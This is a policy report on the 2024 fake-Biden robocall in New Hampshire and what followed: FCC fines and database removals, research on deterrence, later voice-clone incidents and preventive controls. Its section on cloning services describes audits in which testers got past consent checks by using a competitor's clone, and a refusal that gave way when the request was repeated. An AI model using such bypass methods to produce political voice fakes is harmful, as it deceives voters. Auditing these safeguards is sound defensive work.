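In February 2025, the FCC proposed its first fine for breaking its know-your-customer rules, almost $4.5 million against the internet phone company Telnyx. Scammers had used Telnyx's network to call FCC staff and telecommunications lawyers, and the FCC proposed $2,500 for each of about 1,800 calls. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), the proposal had support from both parties, although Commissioner Simington dissented on the same constitutional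 ground as in Kramer's case.

The Telnyx case is the closest parallel to the New Hampshire calls, because the FCC was trying to punish a carrier over a small, brief campaign by a new customer. Telnyx contested the proposed fine. Casem's *In its response, Telnyx pushes for FCC to rescind unfair proposed enforcement* calls the case a form of "lawfare" and a dangerous precedent for the industry. National Law Review's *Telnyx Tells FCC to Back Off* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the FCC had not made a final decision, and Telnyx was objecting to an FCC footnote that listed it among the "bad actors". No decision has come to light since. If the FCC imposes the fine, Telnyx can now refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue.

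Telnyx's supporters complain, with some justification, that the FCC has never explained what its know-your-customer rules require. The rule requires phone companies to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls but doesn't list any. The FCC (2026) has proposed spelling out the steps, describing a "gap" between the current requirement and the rigorous checks consumers need. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) reports that the proposal would also introduce penalties for each call, and might protect companies that use effective AI tools to screen their customers. Clearer rules would make it easier to punish carriers, but carriers would also know which checks are enough.

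The FCC's other large proposal, made in March 2026, was a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam for apparently bringing foreign calls with US caller ID numbers into the country, according to the agency's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026).

### Removal from the database

Expelling a provider from the Robocall Mitigation Database works much faster than fining it, because other phone companies must then stop accepting its calls. In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. On August 6, 2025, it removed 185 companies that had either appeared in at least one traceback as the source or entry point of suspect calls or failed to respond. Later that month it removed another 1,203.

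The removals have continued on a smaller scale. The FCC (2026) expelled 14 providers on September 2, 2026, and gave the rest of the industry two days to block them. On November 13 it expelled eight more that had ignored repeated traceback requests. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) puts the total since January 2025 at more than 1,400. About 85 percent of them were expelled in one batch in August 2025, which the FCC drew from companies with defective filings. The total is therefore a better measure of neglected paperwork than of how many illegal callers lost their carrier.

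Since February 2026 the FCC's rules have also set a standard fine of $10,000 for submitting false or inaccurate information to the database, and $1,000 for failing to update a filing within ten business days. These amounts are small for a large carrier but could matter to a firm with two employees and rented servers. They could be as hard to collect as any other FCC fine.

A company removed from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database may return only with the agency's approval, but its owners may try to register a new company. The FCC took up this problem in July 2026, and its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) asks how to stop bad actors from entering or returning to the database, which has more than 11,000 filings. In November 2026 the agency also tightened the rules on internet phone companies' direct access to US phone numbers, according to Telecompaper's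 *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

State officials have pressed the FCC to go further. The task force that warned Lingo also runs Operation Robocall Roundup, which began in August 2025 with warning letters to 37 providers, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes for Stronger Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls*. A second phase in 2026 has focused on FCC rules. On November 10, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 48 others asked the FCC to improve the database, according to his office's *The Battle Continues* (2026).

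### Complaints and call volume

If this pressure on carriers worked, Americans should be receiving fewer illegal robocalls. The two longest data series differ on whether they are. The FTC counts robocall complaints by fiscal year, which ends in September. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates the national total of robocalls from the calls its users receive. The figures below are rounded.

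| Year | Robocall complaints to the FTC | Robocalls estimated by YouMail |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8 million | 45.9 billion |
| 2021 | 3.4 million | 50.5 billion |
| 2022 | 1.8 million | 50.3 billion |
| 2023 | 1.2 million | 55.0 billion |
| 2024 | 1.1 million | 52.8 billion |

Complaints fell by about two thirds between 2021 and 2024, while the estimated number of calls rose by almost 5 percent. The Congressional Research Service's figure of 4.2 billion calls for April 2026 would come to about 50 billion a year, so the total has hardly changed since 2021.

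Both series could be right. YouMail's total includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls could fall while the total stays level. Complaints began to fall after large carriers had to start signing calls in June 2021, so signing and blocking may have helped. But people also complain less when they ignore calls their phone labels as spam, when they tire of reporting, or when fraudsters send text messages instead. Call volume in 2020 may have been low partly because call centers closed during the pandemic.

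Estimates of scam calls alone are harder to compare from year to year. According to the legal news site Regulatory Oversight, the National Association of Attorneys General puts the 2025 total at 29.6 billion, but that figure includes text messages as well as robocalls.

Neither series can show whether deceptive election calls rose or fell. The FTC's complaints come through the National Do Not Call Registry, which does not cover political calls, and its list of common topics has no category for lies about voting. The 9,581 New Hampshire calls equal about 0.00002 percent of YouMail's total for 2024, so hundreds of campaigns of that size could start or stop without visibly changing the national figures.

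Traceback statistics reflect enforcement more directly, because they record what phone companies did when investigators contacted them. The share of originating providers that warned or cut off the caller fell by 15 percentage points in 2024, the year the FCC penalized Lingo. Providers may have become less willing to act, or investigators may have traced a different mix of calls than in 2023. Investigators also choose cases for their importance rather than at random, so a rise in tracebacks can mean more illegal calls or more investigators.

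### The car-warranty calls

The best evidence that action against carriers can reduce illegal calls comes from the case of a fraud operation run through Sumco Panama and related companies. The operation made more than five billion robocalls about car warranties in the first three months of 2021. Two of the people behind it, Roy Cox and Aaron Michael Jones, were already banned from telemarketing for life after earlier lawsuits.

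In July 2022 the FCC warned eight carriers to stop accepting the operation's calls, and two weeks later it ordered every US phone company to block them. When the FCC announced the $300 million fine in August 2023, which nobody has paid, it cited an estimate by RoboKiller, another call-blocking app, that car-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99 percent since June 2022. Most of the fall must therefore have come before the fine.

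The measurement has weaknesses. RoboKiller sells protection against robocalls and extrapolates from its own customers' phones, and the FCC had an interest in publicizing a success. Ohio's attorney general also sued the operation in the same month as the blocking order, so the lawsuit may have frightened some participants into stopping. But ordinary fluctuation or a modest error in the sample could not explain a 99 percent fall, and the fall followed an order that directly cut off the calls. The lifetime bans, by contrast, had not stopped Cox and Jones.

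The blocking order apparently ended this operation but had no visible effect on robocalls in general. YouMail's estimate of robocalls nationwide rose by almost five billion between 2022 and 2023. Some of the same people may have moved to other kinds of fraud, or other callers may have used the spare capacity.

### Why one evening's calls are different

The results of enforcement against mass fraud calls may not carry over to election calls, mainly because there is less time to act. Sumco's operation ran for many months, so an order in July 2022 could still prevent a very large number of calls. Kramer's calls were over in about an hour, and the FCC did not threaten Lingo with blocking until 16 days after the calls and 14 days after the primary. Even the two-day deadline for blocking an expelled provider is longer than the roughly 36 hours between Kramer's calls and the opening of most polling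 places.

Kramer's campaign was also far smaller than the Sumco operation, which at its average rate in early 2021 made as many calls every 15 seconds as Kramer made in total. Much of the tracing system looks for patterns on Sumco's scale. According to the Industry Traceback Group's policies, a campaign is a group of nearly identical calls, often numbering in the hundreds of thousands or millions. ZipDX's monitoring depends on calls reaching its own numbers, which a caller working from a list of registered New Hampshire Democrats would probably never dial.

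A car-warranty scammer needs a few victims from every million calls, so blocking even half of those calls can make the business unprofitable. But a caller who wants to mislead voters does not need revenue from the calls and may be satisfied if a few thousand people hear the message or if reporters cover it. Kramer could have paid much more per call without changing his plans.

Both kinds of caller use the same phone companies, so a carrier that becomes more careful about customers in general could hinder a political caller who opens a new account. It would have less effect on a caller like Kramer, who used an established broadcaster with a long record of ordinary traffic.

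### Are carriers the easiest to deter?

The case for penalizing phone companies is strong. A carrier with a network and a large customer base cannot disappear as easily as a caller, and it must deal with the FCC every year. It also earns almost nothing from any one campaign. At the wholesale rate of under a penny a minute, 3,978 short calls would have brought Lingo about $40, and it agreed to pay $1 million for signing them. When a penalty is so much larger than the revenue, even a small chance of one should persuade a sensible company to refuse doubtful traffic.

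Lingo's behavior partly supports this. It settled within months, accepted detailed supervision and changed how it signs calls. But suspect calls kept crossing its network, and the task force warned it twice. A company that carries millions of calls for other providers may decide that occasional penalties cost less than checking every source.

The argument also applies to only part of the industry. The small internet-based providers that specialize in robocall traffic may be no more solvent or long-lived than the callers they serve. Expulsion from the database can close such a provider, but that deters its owners only if they cannot easily open another.

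Even a solvent carrier can act only on what it knows. Lingo never heard the fake Biden message, and the penalty gave it a reason to check phone numbers, not content. If penalties make carriers more cautious but no better at identifying false messages, carriers may also turn away honest campaigns that call in large numbers just before an election.

Voice broadcasters are arguably a better target than carriers, because they receive the recording itself. A company such as Voice Broadcasting also depends on repeat business from campaigns. Yet in this case the FCC penalized the carrier, and only a private lawsuit made the broadcaster listen to its clients' recordings. The consent judgment binds two affiliated companies, and no general federal rule requires their competitors to listen to recordings.

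## Did punishment deter others? Research on deterrence and incidents since 2024

No general rule requires voice broadcasters to listen to the calls they send, so preventing the next deceptive call depends largely on whether the person planning it fears the consequences. Criminologists have studied deterrence for decades, and the elections since January 2024 offer a rough test of whether the enforcement against Steve Kramer deterred anyone else.

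### What a $6 million fine costs a would-be caller

The economist Gary Becker published the classic model of deterrence in 1968. A person weighs the gain from an offense against its cost, and counts the punishment only in proportion to how likely it is. For a fine, the calculation has four parts:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × chance of a fine once caught × share of the fine paid × amount of the fine

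Kramer was fined $6 million, and past collection rates suggest a range for the share paid. At the low end, the FCC collected $33 of every $1 million in fines between 2015 and early 2019. In the middle, the FTC collected 8 percent across 125 finished cases. The high end is payment in full, which nobody on the FCC's list of ten unpaid fines is known to have made.

The chances of being caught and fined are harder to estimate. Investigators found Kramer, Burkman and Wohl, but they never publicly named anyone for the 2020 "stay home" calls, and some callers may have escaped notice. As a guess, suppose a caller has a 50% chance of being caught and, if caught, a 50% chance of being fined. The overall chance of a fine is then 25%.

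| Share of the $6 million paid | Expected penalty if a fine is certain | Expected penalty at one chance in four | Compared with the $150 recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $33 per million | About $200 | About $50 | One third |
| Middle: 8 percent | $480,000 | $120,000 | 800 times |
| High: all of it | $6 million | $1.5 million | 10,000 times |

The expected penalty depends almost entirely on the share of the fine that is paid. Going from the low row to the high one multiplies the expected penalty by 30,000, while going from a one-in-four chance of a fine to certainty multiplies it by four. On the low assumption, even a caller who was sure of a fine would expect to lose only about $50 more than the recording cost. On the middle assumption, a one-in-3,200 chance of a fine would be enough to raise the expected penalty above $150.

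A caller like Kramer probably falls between the low and middle rows. Kramer is easier to find than most telemarketers, but no court has ordered him to pay the FCC anything.

The formula also treats the size of a fine and the share paid as independent, though for most individuals they are not. Someone who owns $200,000 can't lose much more than that, whether the fine is $6 million or the $42 million that the law allowed. Delay also reduces a fine's value, because the FCC charges no interest on unpaid fines. If a suit against Kramer ended in 2034 and he then paid the $6 million in full, the payment would be worth about $3.7 million at the time of the fine, assuming 5 percent interest a year.

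The $150 is a poor measure of the gain that the expected penalty has to outweigh in Becker's model. It excludes what Kramer paid for the calls themselves, and outsiders can't observe the gain. A consultant might want to please a client, and a partisan might put a very high value on keeping a few thousand opponents at home. The formula also counts only the fine. Kramer faced prison as well, and that prospect may have worried other consultants far more than an FCC fine.

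### Being caught matters more than the size of the penalty

In the plain formula, a 1% chance of a $6 million fine is equivalent to a certain fine of $60,000. Durlauf and Nagin study the same trade-off for prison sentences, holding the product of likelihood and length constant and asking how a policymaker should balance the two. Most of the evidence suggests that this balance matters a great deal to offenders, whereas the formula implies that it should hardly matter.

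The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people more effectively than the severity of what follows. He bases his view of severity on five studies that he finds convincing:

- David Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court-ordered fines. An imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay.
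- Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with 25 years or more for a third serious felony. Those with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people whose trial for a second strike had ended in a lesser conviction.
- Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect from longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia.
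- David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin. The drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.
- Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood in the eyes of the law, but found no convincing change in how often they reported offending.

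Nagin infers that slightly lengthening a short prison sentence can change behavior, while adding years to a long one has little effect. Something similar probably holds for fines, since a person who can't pay $6 million has no more to fear from a $12 million fine.

The trial on overdue fines is the most relevant to the FCC's problem. Courts got people to pay by making an unpleasant consequence nearly certain, and it didn't have to be severe. The FCC can't make such a threat, because the Supreme Court has confirmed that ignoring a forfeiture order carries no penalty. The nearest equivalent in Kramer's case is the federal injunction, which a judge could enforce through contempt proceedings if Kramer made similar calls again.

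Nagin also points out that "certainty" combines the probabilities of being apprehended, then convicted, then sentenced, and that equal changes in these probabilities need not have equal effects. Apprehension may matter most because, whatever a court later decides, friends and family disapprove and the person may lose work and standing. Political consultants depend on their reputation with clients, so damage to it could be the worst consequence they face. If so, the news reports that exposed Kramer within five weeks of the calls may have done more to discourage other consultants than the fine did.

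Researchers agree less about speed. Tyler (2024), reviewing work on how people perceive risk, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is more cautious about speed because some people would rather get a prison term over with. He makes an exception for fines, which are always better for the offender to pay later. Kramer received no sentence for the calls, and Burkman and Wohl waited 63 months for their Michigan sentence, so enforcement against election robocalls does badly on speed as well.

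The severity of punishment can matter too. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics*, a 2021 review of the economic literature, also finds that people mostly respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, but it cites newer studies, designed to separate cause from correlation, in which penalties did reduce crime and reoffending. Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, and people who plan one robocall before one election may reason differently. Because they have time to think, and some have lawyers, they might be more sensitive to the odds of punishment than a car thief, but also more likely to learn how rarely the FCC collects its fines.

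### Studies closer to robocalls and elections

No published study appears to have measured whether punishing one robocaller discourages others. In *Scam Robocalls* (2022), two advocacy groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argue that the FCC's approach had not solved the problem of scam calls and that FTC lawsuits were unlikely to. Their argument is about the total number of calls, so it can't distinguish callers who ignored the risk of punishment from callers who never heard of it.

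Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, collected better data on the calls themselves. The researchers, who work for the communications company Infobip, set up more than 100,000 phone numbers as bait and recorded details of 8.7 million calls over nine months. Callers targeted Americans far more than anyone else. The researchers think the low chance of being caught attracts callers, because calls can come from any country and the rules differ between countries. This seems reasonable, but the study did not test it.

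A simple comparison between countries can't show whether American penalties work. The United States has some of the best-known robocall fines and also the worst robocall problem, but places with more of an offense may punish it more. Nagin criticized early deterrence research on these grounds, since crime affects punishment as well as the other way round.

Trends within the United States are slightly more informative, and they worsened in 2025. The FTC figures that Altwlkany and colleagues cite imply about 1.1 million robocall complaints in 2024 and 1.6 million in 2025, a rise of roughly 45 percent after three years of decline. They also report that the volume of scam and telemarketing calls grew by 15.6 percent in 2025. None of these figures measure lies about voting. The increases followed several of the FCC's largest fines, but they are little evidence of how the mass removal of phone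 companies from the FCC's database affected calls, because that came only in August 2025.

The most relevant research on an election offense comes from Brazil, where vote buying had long been illegal but was rarely prosecuted. Nichter's *Vote Buying in Brazil* describes how more than a million people signed a petition for a new law in the late 1990s. After it passed, prosecutions rose sharply, and handing out gifts during campaigns became the most common reason for politicians to lose their posts, with more than a thousand removals. This shows that a country can make punishment for an election offense far more likely, but not that politicians bought fewer votes, since more prosecutions could reveal more of what was already happening.

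Brazil's sanction, loss of office, also suited the offense because it took away what the politician had bought votes to win. A robocaller usually holds no office that a court could take away. If a consultant arranged the calls, the candidate may not have known about them, as Dean Phillips said of Kramer's calls.

### Cloned voices and voters, 2023 to 2026

The best-known recordings that used a cloned voice to mislead the public about politics appeared within one year, before any penalty for such a recording could have deterred others.

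| Date and place | What the recording did | Who made or ordered it | Channel | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, Chicago | Made mayoral candidate Paul Vallas appear to excuse police killings | An anonymous account posing as a news outlet posted it | Twitter | None known |
| September 2023, Slovakia | Made a party leader appear to discuss rigging the election | Unknown | Social media | None known |
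| November 2023, London | Made Mayor Sadiq Khan appear to disparage Remembrance weekend | Unknown | Social media | Police found no offense |
| January 2024, New Hampshire | Made President Biden appear to tell voters to skip the primary | Steve Kramer | Robocall | Acquittal, an unpaid fine and a civil judgment |

Only the New Hampshire recording told people not to vote, and only that one reached them by phone. It is also the only one whose maker is publicly known, probably because a robocall leaves records with several companies, while an anonymous social media account may leave very few.

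No second mass call in a cloned politician's voice appears to have reached American voters between January 2024 and the midterms of November 3, 2026, but the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none took place. Recipients exposed the New Hampshire call within a day because it copied the president and because Kramer had put a party veteran's number on it. A fake county clerk who called a few hundred landlines might never have made the news. In early 2024, Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a policy organization, told National Public Radio (NPR) that fakes in a local mayor's race would be harder to deal with because there might be no local reporters to check them (WYSU, *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*).

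People continued to imitate politicians for other purposes. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages to get into their targets' accounts. By the time it updated the warning that December, the impostors had also posed as members of Congress and White House officials, and the activity went back to at least 2023, according to Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns*. FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (2026) reports that complaints to the FBI about government impersonation of every kind rose from 14,200 in 2023 to 17,300 in 2024 and 32,500 in 2025. Many of these scams began in overseas call centers.

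In mid-October 2026 the FBI issued a warning about the midterms. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, reports that fraudsters were using AI to produce convincing voices, images and messages that impersonated candidates and campaigns, in order to get donations, payment for merchandise that never arrived, or personal information. The FBI had published a similar alert, *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024), before the 2024 election.

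The warning therefore concerned theft and doesn't count as a repeat of New Hampshire, though one of the schemes could affect voters in much the same way as voter suppression. A text or email tells recipients that they are not registered to vote and links to a fake state registration page, which collects their details for identity theft. A voter who believed the message might think they could not vote, or that they had just registered when they had not, although the theft doesn't depend on either mistake.

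New York's attorney general, Letitia James, whose office had sued Burkman and Wohl, also warned voters that month not to rely on realistic AI audio or video for election information. According to *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026), her office was just as concerned about ordinary chatbots that give people the wrong polling place or deadline. Punishment can't deter those errors because no one intends to deceive.

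### The Fulton County texts

On election day 2026, voters in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, reported text messages claiming that their polling places had changed. The county said it had not sent them. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said that "a few voters" had reported misleading texts and told people to check their polling place on the state's website (95.5 WSB, *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters*, 2026). *Here We Go Again* (Charles, 2026) reports that nobody knew how many people had received the texts. No sender has been publicly identified.

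Penalties may have pushed deceivers from calls to texts. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders respond to risk by changing how they offend instead of stopping. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a 2021 review of 34 studies, describes drug offenders who adapt their methods, some to make punishment less likely and others to make it milder. A political operative who had followed Kramer's trial might likewise conclude that phone calls leave too many records.

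The texts could equally be an old trick in a newer medium. Voters in Guelph, Ontario, received the same lie by recorded call in 2011. Since then, campaigns of every kind have moved to texting, because that is where voters are. By July 2026 some were using AI programs that hold text conversations in a candidate's style (Javaid, 2026, *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, NPR). Someone who wanted to mislead voters would have followed them there even without fearing punishment. A message about a polling place also doesn't need a famous voice, so cloning offers little advantage.

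Telling the two apart would take facts that nobody has. If investigators found the sender, they could look for evidence that the person had rejected a robocall as too risky. Otherwise, researchers would need counts of false voting messages by channel for several elections before and after 2024. A fall in calls matched by a rise in texts would suggest a shift, although some of that rise would come from the general move to texting.

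In another dispute over texts, Noah Kai Newkirk, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona, asked the state's attorney general in June 2026 to investigate AI-generated persuasion texts that he said the Israeli government was funding through an American consultant's firm (Raw Story, *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG*, 2026). The dispute did not involve false voting information, so even if his allegation is true, it concerns a different problem from lying to people about where to vote.

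### Slovakia, London and South Korea

The faked Slovak recording appeared days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, who led a pro-Western party, seemed to discuss rigging votes and raising the price of beer. His party lost to one led by a pro-Russian politician. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told NPR there was a "plausible case" that the fake had affected the result, but nobody has established that it did. The timing matters more for deterrence, because whoever made the recording got any benefit from it before an investigation could begin. No prosecution of its maker appears to have followed.

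A fake audio recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, spread in November 2023, shortly before a pro-Palestinian march that fell on Armistice Day. Khan later said it had come close to causing serious disorder. The Metropolitan Police reviewed the audio and concluded that it was not a criminal offense. The threat of punishment can't deter an act that the law doesn't forbid, however likely police are to find the person responsible.

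Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic AI-made audio, images and video in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, with up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (roughly $35,000). These severe penalties were not enough to prevent violations. The National Election Commission counted 388 around the parliamentary election of April 2024 and about 10,500 around the presidential election of June 2025, some 27 times as many.

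The increase is too large to dismiss, but it is a poor measure of lies to voters. The ban covers flattering or harmless fakes as well as malicious ones, AI tools became far more common between the two elections, and officials probably got better at finding posts. Nearly all of these cases seem to have ended with a request to remove the post, and very few with a prosecution. The law therefore set a severe penalty for posting a fake in 2025, but the most likely consequence was a deleted post. Based on Nagin's conclusion, that combination should be a weak deterrent.

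### Whom punishment can reach

Kramer's case suggests that investigators can find a consultant who works through ordinary companies. On February 6, 2024, 16 days after the calls, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) announced that the state had traced them to Life Corp., which gave investigators Kramer's name a day later. According to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Issues Bipartisan Warning*, attorneys general across the country also jointly warned the company, its owner and its executives that the company might be breaking federal and state law if it didn't stop any unlawful calls immediately. Life Corp. had an address, equipment and other customers to lose, and it later accepted court-ordered screening of every campaign.

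The research and the record are fairly consistent about such people and firms. They are likely to be caught because their vendors keep files, and they face informal consequences even when the formal ones come to nothing. A consultant considering a voice-cloned call in 2026 would know that Kramer's name became public within five weeks and that he stood trial.

A caller abroad is hard to punish. American prosecutors would need another government's help to identify and arrest the person, and the FCC can't realistically collect a fine from someone with no property in the United States. Social media companies can suspend accounts without an arrest, though this doesn't punish anyone. Markovic also reports that X suspended more than 13,000 accounts in 2026 that it linked to foreign influence from Iran, Russia and China.

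Some anonymous domestic callers are caught and others are not. The Guelph caller used a false name and a prepaid phone, but prosecutors still convicted Michael Sona. The people behind the Fulton County texts and the 2020 "stay home" calls have so far not been named. Whether such callers are identified depends on how careful they are, and later callers can learn from each public trial what to avoid. Kramer's trial showed that investigators can easily find emails to a broadcaster and a payment by a relative.

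Publicity seekers are the hardest to fit into Becker's model, because a penalty that would deter an ordinary consultant may add to their gain. Kramer says he wanted to draw attention to AI, and the FCC's fine and his trial brought him more attention. OECD's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls impersonating Biden to suppress voters*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, lists more than 30 news articles about the trial, from American local papers to sites in India. Several have Kramer's statement that he had no regrets in the headline.

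### Could fear explain the silence?

There is a serious argument that punishment deterred others. After January 2024, cloning a voice became easier, anyone could still hire a broadcaster, and control of Congress was at stake in 2026. If nothing had been holding people back, somebody should have copied Kramer, yet no copy is known. Investigators also found him quickly, which deterrence research ranks as the most important factor. Prosecutors charged him with felonies four months later, and other consultants could read about it. The charges could have deterred them even if they doubted that the FCC would ever collect $6 million.

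Lawful groups do pay attention to the rules. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC for permission to call mobile phones with artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, without the recipients' consent. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer objected in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) that this could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices just before the election. The FCC told Reuters it had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

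Club for Growth asked for permission instead of simply making the calls, probably because its expected penalty was high. The TCPA lets each recipient sue for $500 a call, so 10,000 unlawful calls could cost $5 million, and an organization with donors and a bank account would have to pay a judgment. Under the expected-penalty formula, it belongs in the high row of the table. But its caution is weak evidence of how penalties affect people who intend to lie.

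The absence of known copies is only weak evidence of deterrence, because such calls were rare to begin with. Suppose that, without any punishment, one cloned mass call would have been expected between February 2024 and the 2026 midterms. If such calls occur independently, the chance of seeing none would still be about 37 percent. It would fall to about 5 percent if three calls had been expected. Nobody knows whether one or three is closer to the true number, and one call in New Hampshire isn't enough to estimate it.

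Timing also counts against fear of official penalties as the main explanation for the lack of imitators. The penalties looked weaker from June 2025, when a jury acquitted Kramer on every count. He refused to pay the voters who had sued him, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that he could ignore the FCC's order. If fear of those penalties had been holding imitators back, more of them should have appeared before the midterms, but none is known to have done so. Perhaps few people followed the later developments, or the arrest and trial were frightening enough whatever the verdict. Few people may have wanted to make such calls anyway, now that a false text or a faked video is at least as easy to send and voters have learned to distrust a politician's voice on the phone.

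## Tests of preventive controls: voice-cloning services, caller ID and detection

Preventive controls may stop a caller who doesn't fear punishment. The caller needs a recording, a broadcaster that will accept it, and phone companies that will sign and carry the calls. Software or a person may then recognize the fake. Researchers, companies and regulators have tested most of these controls, though seldom on election calls.

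### Whose voice will a cloning service copy?

A voice-cloning service can demand proof that the speaker consents, such as a recording of them reading a set statement. It can also refuse to copy voices on a blocked list, such as those of presidential candidates. Both controls act before a fake exists. The service can add a watermark, a signal in the audio that software can find but listeners don't notice, though this helps only if somebody later looks for it. It can also keep records that tie each clip to an account, which mostly help investigators.

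The most detailed public test of these safeguards is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). The center, which campaigns against online disinformation, chose six popular voice-cloning tools by web traffic and asked each one for five false statements in the voices of eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union. One of the statements urged people not to vote.

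| Tool | Convincing fakes, out of 40 | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |

Overall, 193 of 240 attempts (80 percent) produced a convincing fake. ElevenLabs was the only company that reliably refused any attempts. It blocked all 25 attempts to copy the five American and British politicians, but 14 of 15 attempts with the three EU politicians produced convincing fakes. A list of blocked voices seems to work well for the people on it, who by then included Biden, but it will probably never include county clerks.

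Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a recording of the speaker reading a specific statement. The researchers got around this by generating the statement with a different cloning tool, so each company's consent check depended on its competitors having effective checks too. Invideo AI also refused a statement about bomb threats at polling stations for two of the politicians, but accepted it when the researchers repeated the request.

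Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, covered four of the same tools along with Lovo and Resemble AI. It concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to confirm, by ticking a box or something similar, that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI asked for more, but the testers could easily get past Descript's recorded consent statement. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Consumer Reports (2025) said that many of the services did not collect identifying information about their customers, which would make accounts hard to trace.

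ElevenLabs did best in the 2024 audit and poorly in the 2025 one because the first tested whether services blocked famous people's voices and the second tested whether they checked for consent. A blocked list covers a few famous people, whereas a consent check could cover everyone, including local officials whose voices are on recordings of town meetings. No comparable audit from 2026 appears to be public, and the companies may have changed their checks since the 2025 audit.

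### What ElevenLabs did after the Biden call

Pindrop, a company that sells tools for detecting voice fraud, analyzed the New Hampshire recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had produced it. The FCC cited that finding in its order against Steve Kramer. Bloomberg reported in the week of the primary that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. The 2024 audit shows that by May ElevenLabs was refusing to copy Biden's voice.

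ElevenLabs suspended the account within days, well before investigators had Kramer's name. The account belonged to Paul Carpenter, the magician Kramer had hired, so a quick subpoena to the company might have led to Kramer sooner than the phone records did. A subpoena could not have protected the primary, because the calls were over before anyone had reason to look for the account.

The block on Biden's voice is more useful, since it would stop someone from repeating exactly what Carpenter did. But in the same month that ElevenLabs passed this test, Speechify and PlayHT produced every fake the researchers requested, including one of Biden discouraging people from voting, so Carpenter could have used either of those services instead.

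### Models that anyone can download

All of these safeguards work only when a company runs the software. Someone who downloads a voice model and runs it on their own computer faces no consent screen or blocked list and leaves no account to trace. A company can't reliably take back a model that people have downloaded. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a freely downloadable speech model, in August 2025. Within weeks it found that people were misusing the model and withdrew the code, but others already had copies and continued to share them.

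Watermarks have the same problem, because a user who controls the software can often switch them off. A watermark left on would still have to survive an ordinary phone line, which removes the highest and lowest frequencies and compresses the rest. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants companies to adopt watermarks but does not consider them a complete solution to fake audio.

Cloning services can therefore stop careless users more easily than determined ones. Stopping careless users is still useful, since Kramer relied on an acquaintance who used a commercial website, and a consultant in a hurry will probably choose the easiest tool available. But using a downloaded model takes only slightly more effort than using a website, and the difference is shrinking, so it would be unwise to rely on it for long.

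### The broadcaster's chance to listen

The recording went next to the voice broadcaster. According to the FCC, Kramer emailed the fake Biden message to Voice Broadcasting on Saturday, January 20, 2024, about half an hour after sending a list of names and numbers. The list's file name identified it as New Hampshire Democrats who had voted in the 2020 presidential primary. The company emailed an audio file of the message back to him at 2:34 on Sunday afternoon, and the calls were due to start at 6:15.

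Voice Broadcasting had the recording overnight and returned it almost four hours before the first call. The message takes less than a minute to play, so a reviewer would have had time to ask why a consultant with no evident connection to Biden's campaign was sending a message in Biden's voice.

A reviewer can stop such a call, without being able to tell that the speech is synthetic, by recognizing the speaker and asking the client for proof that the speaker agreed. This resembles the cloning services' consent checks, except that a person can phone the speaker's office to confirm the consent. The check also works on recordings made with a downloaded model or by a human impersonator.

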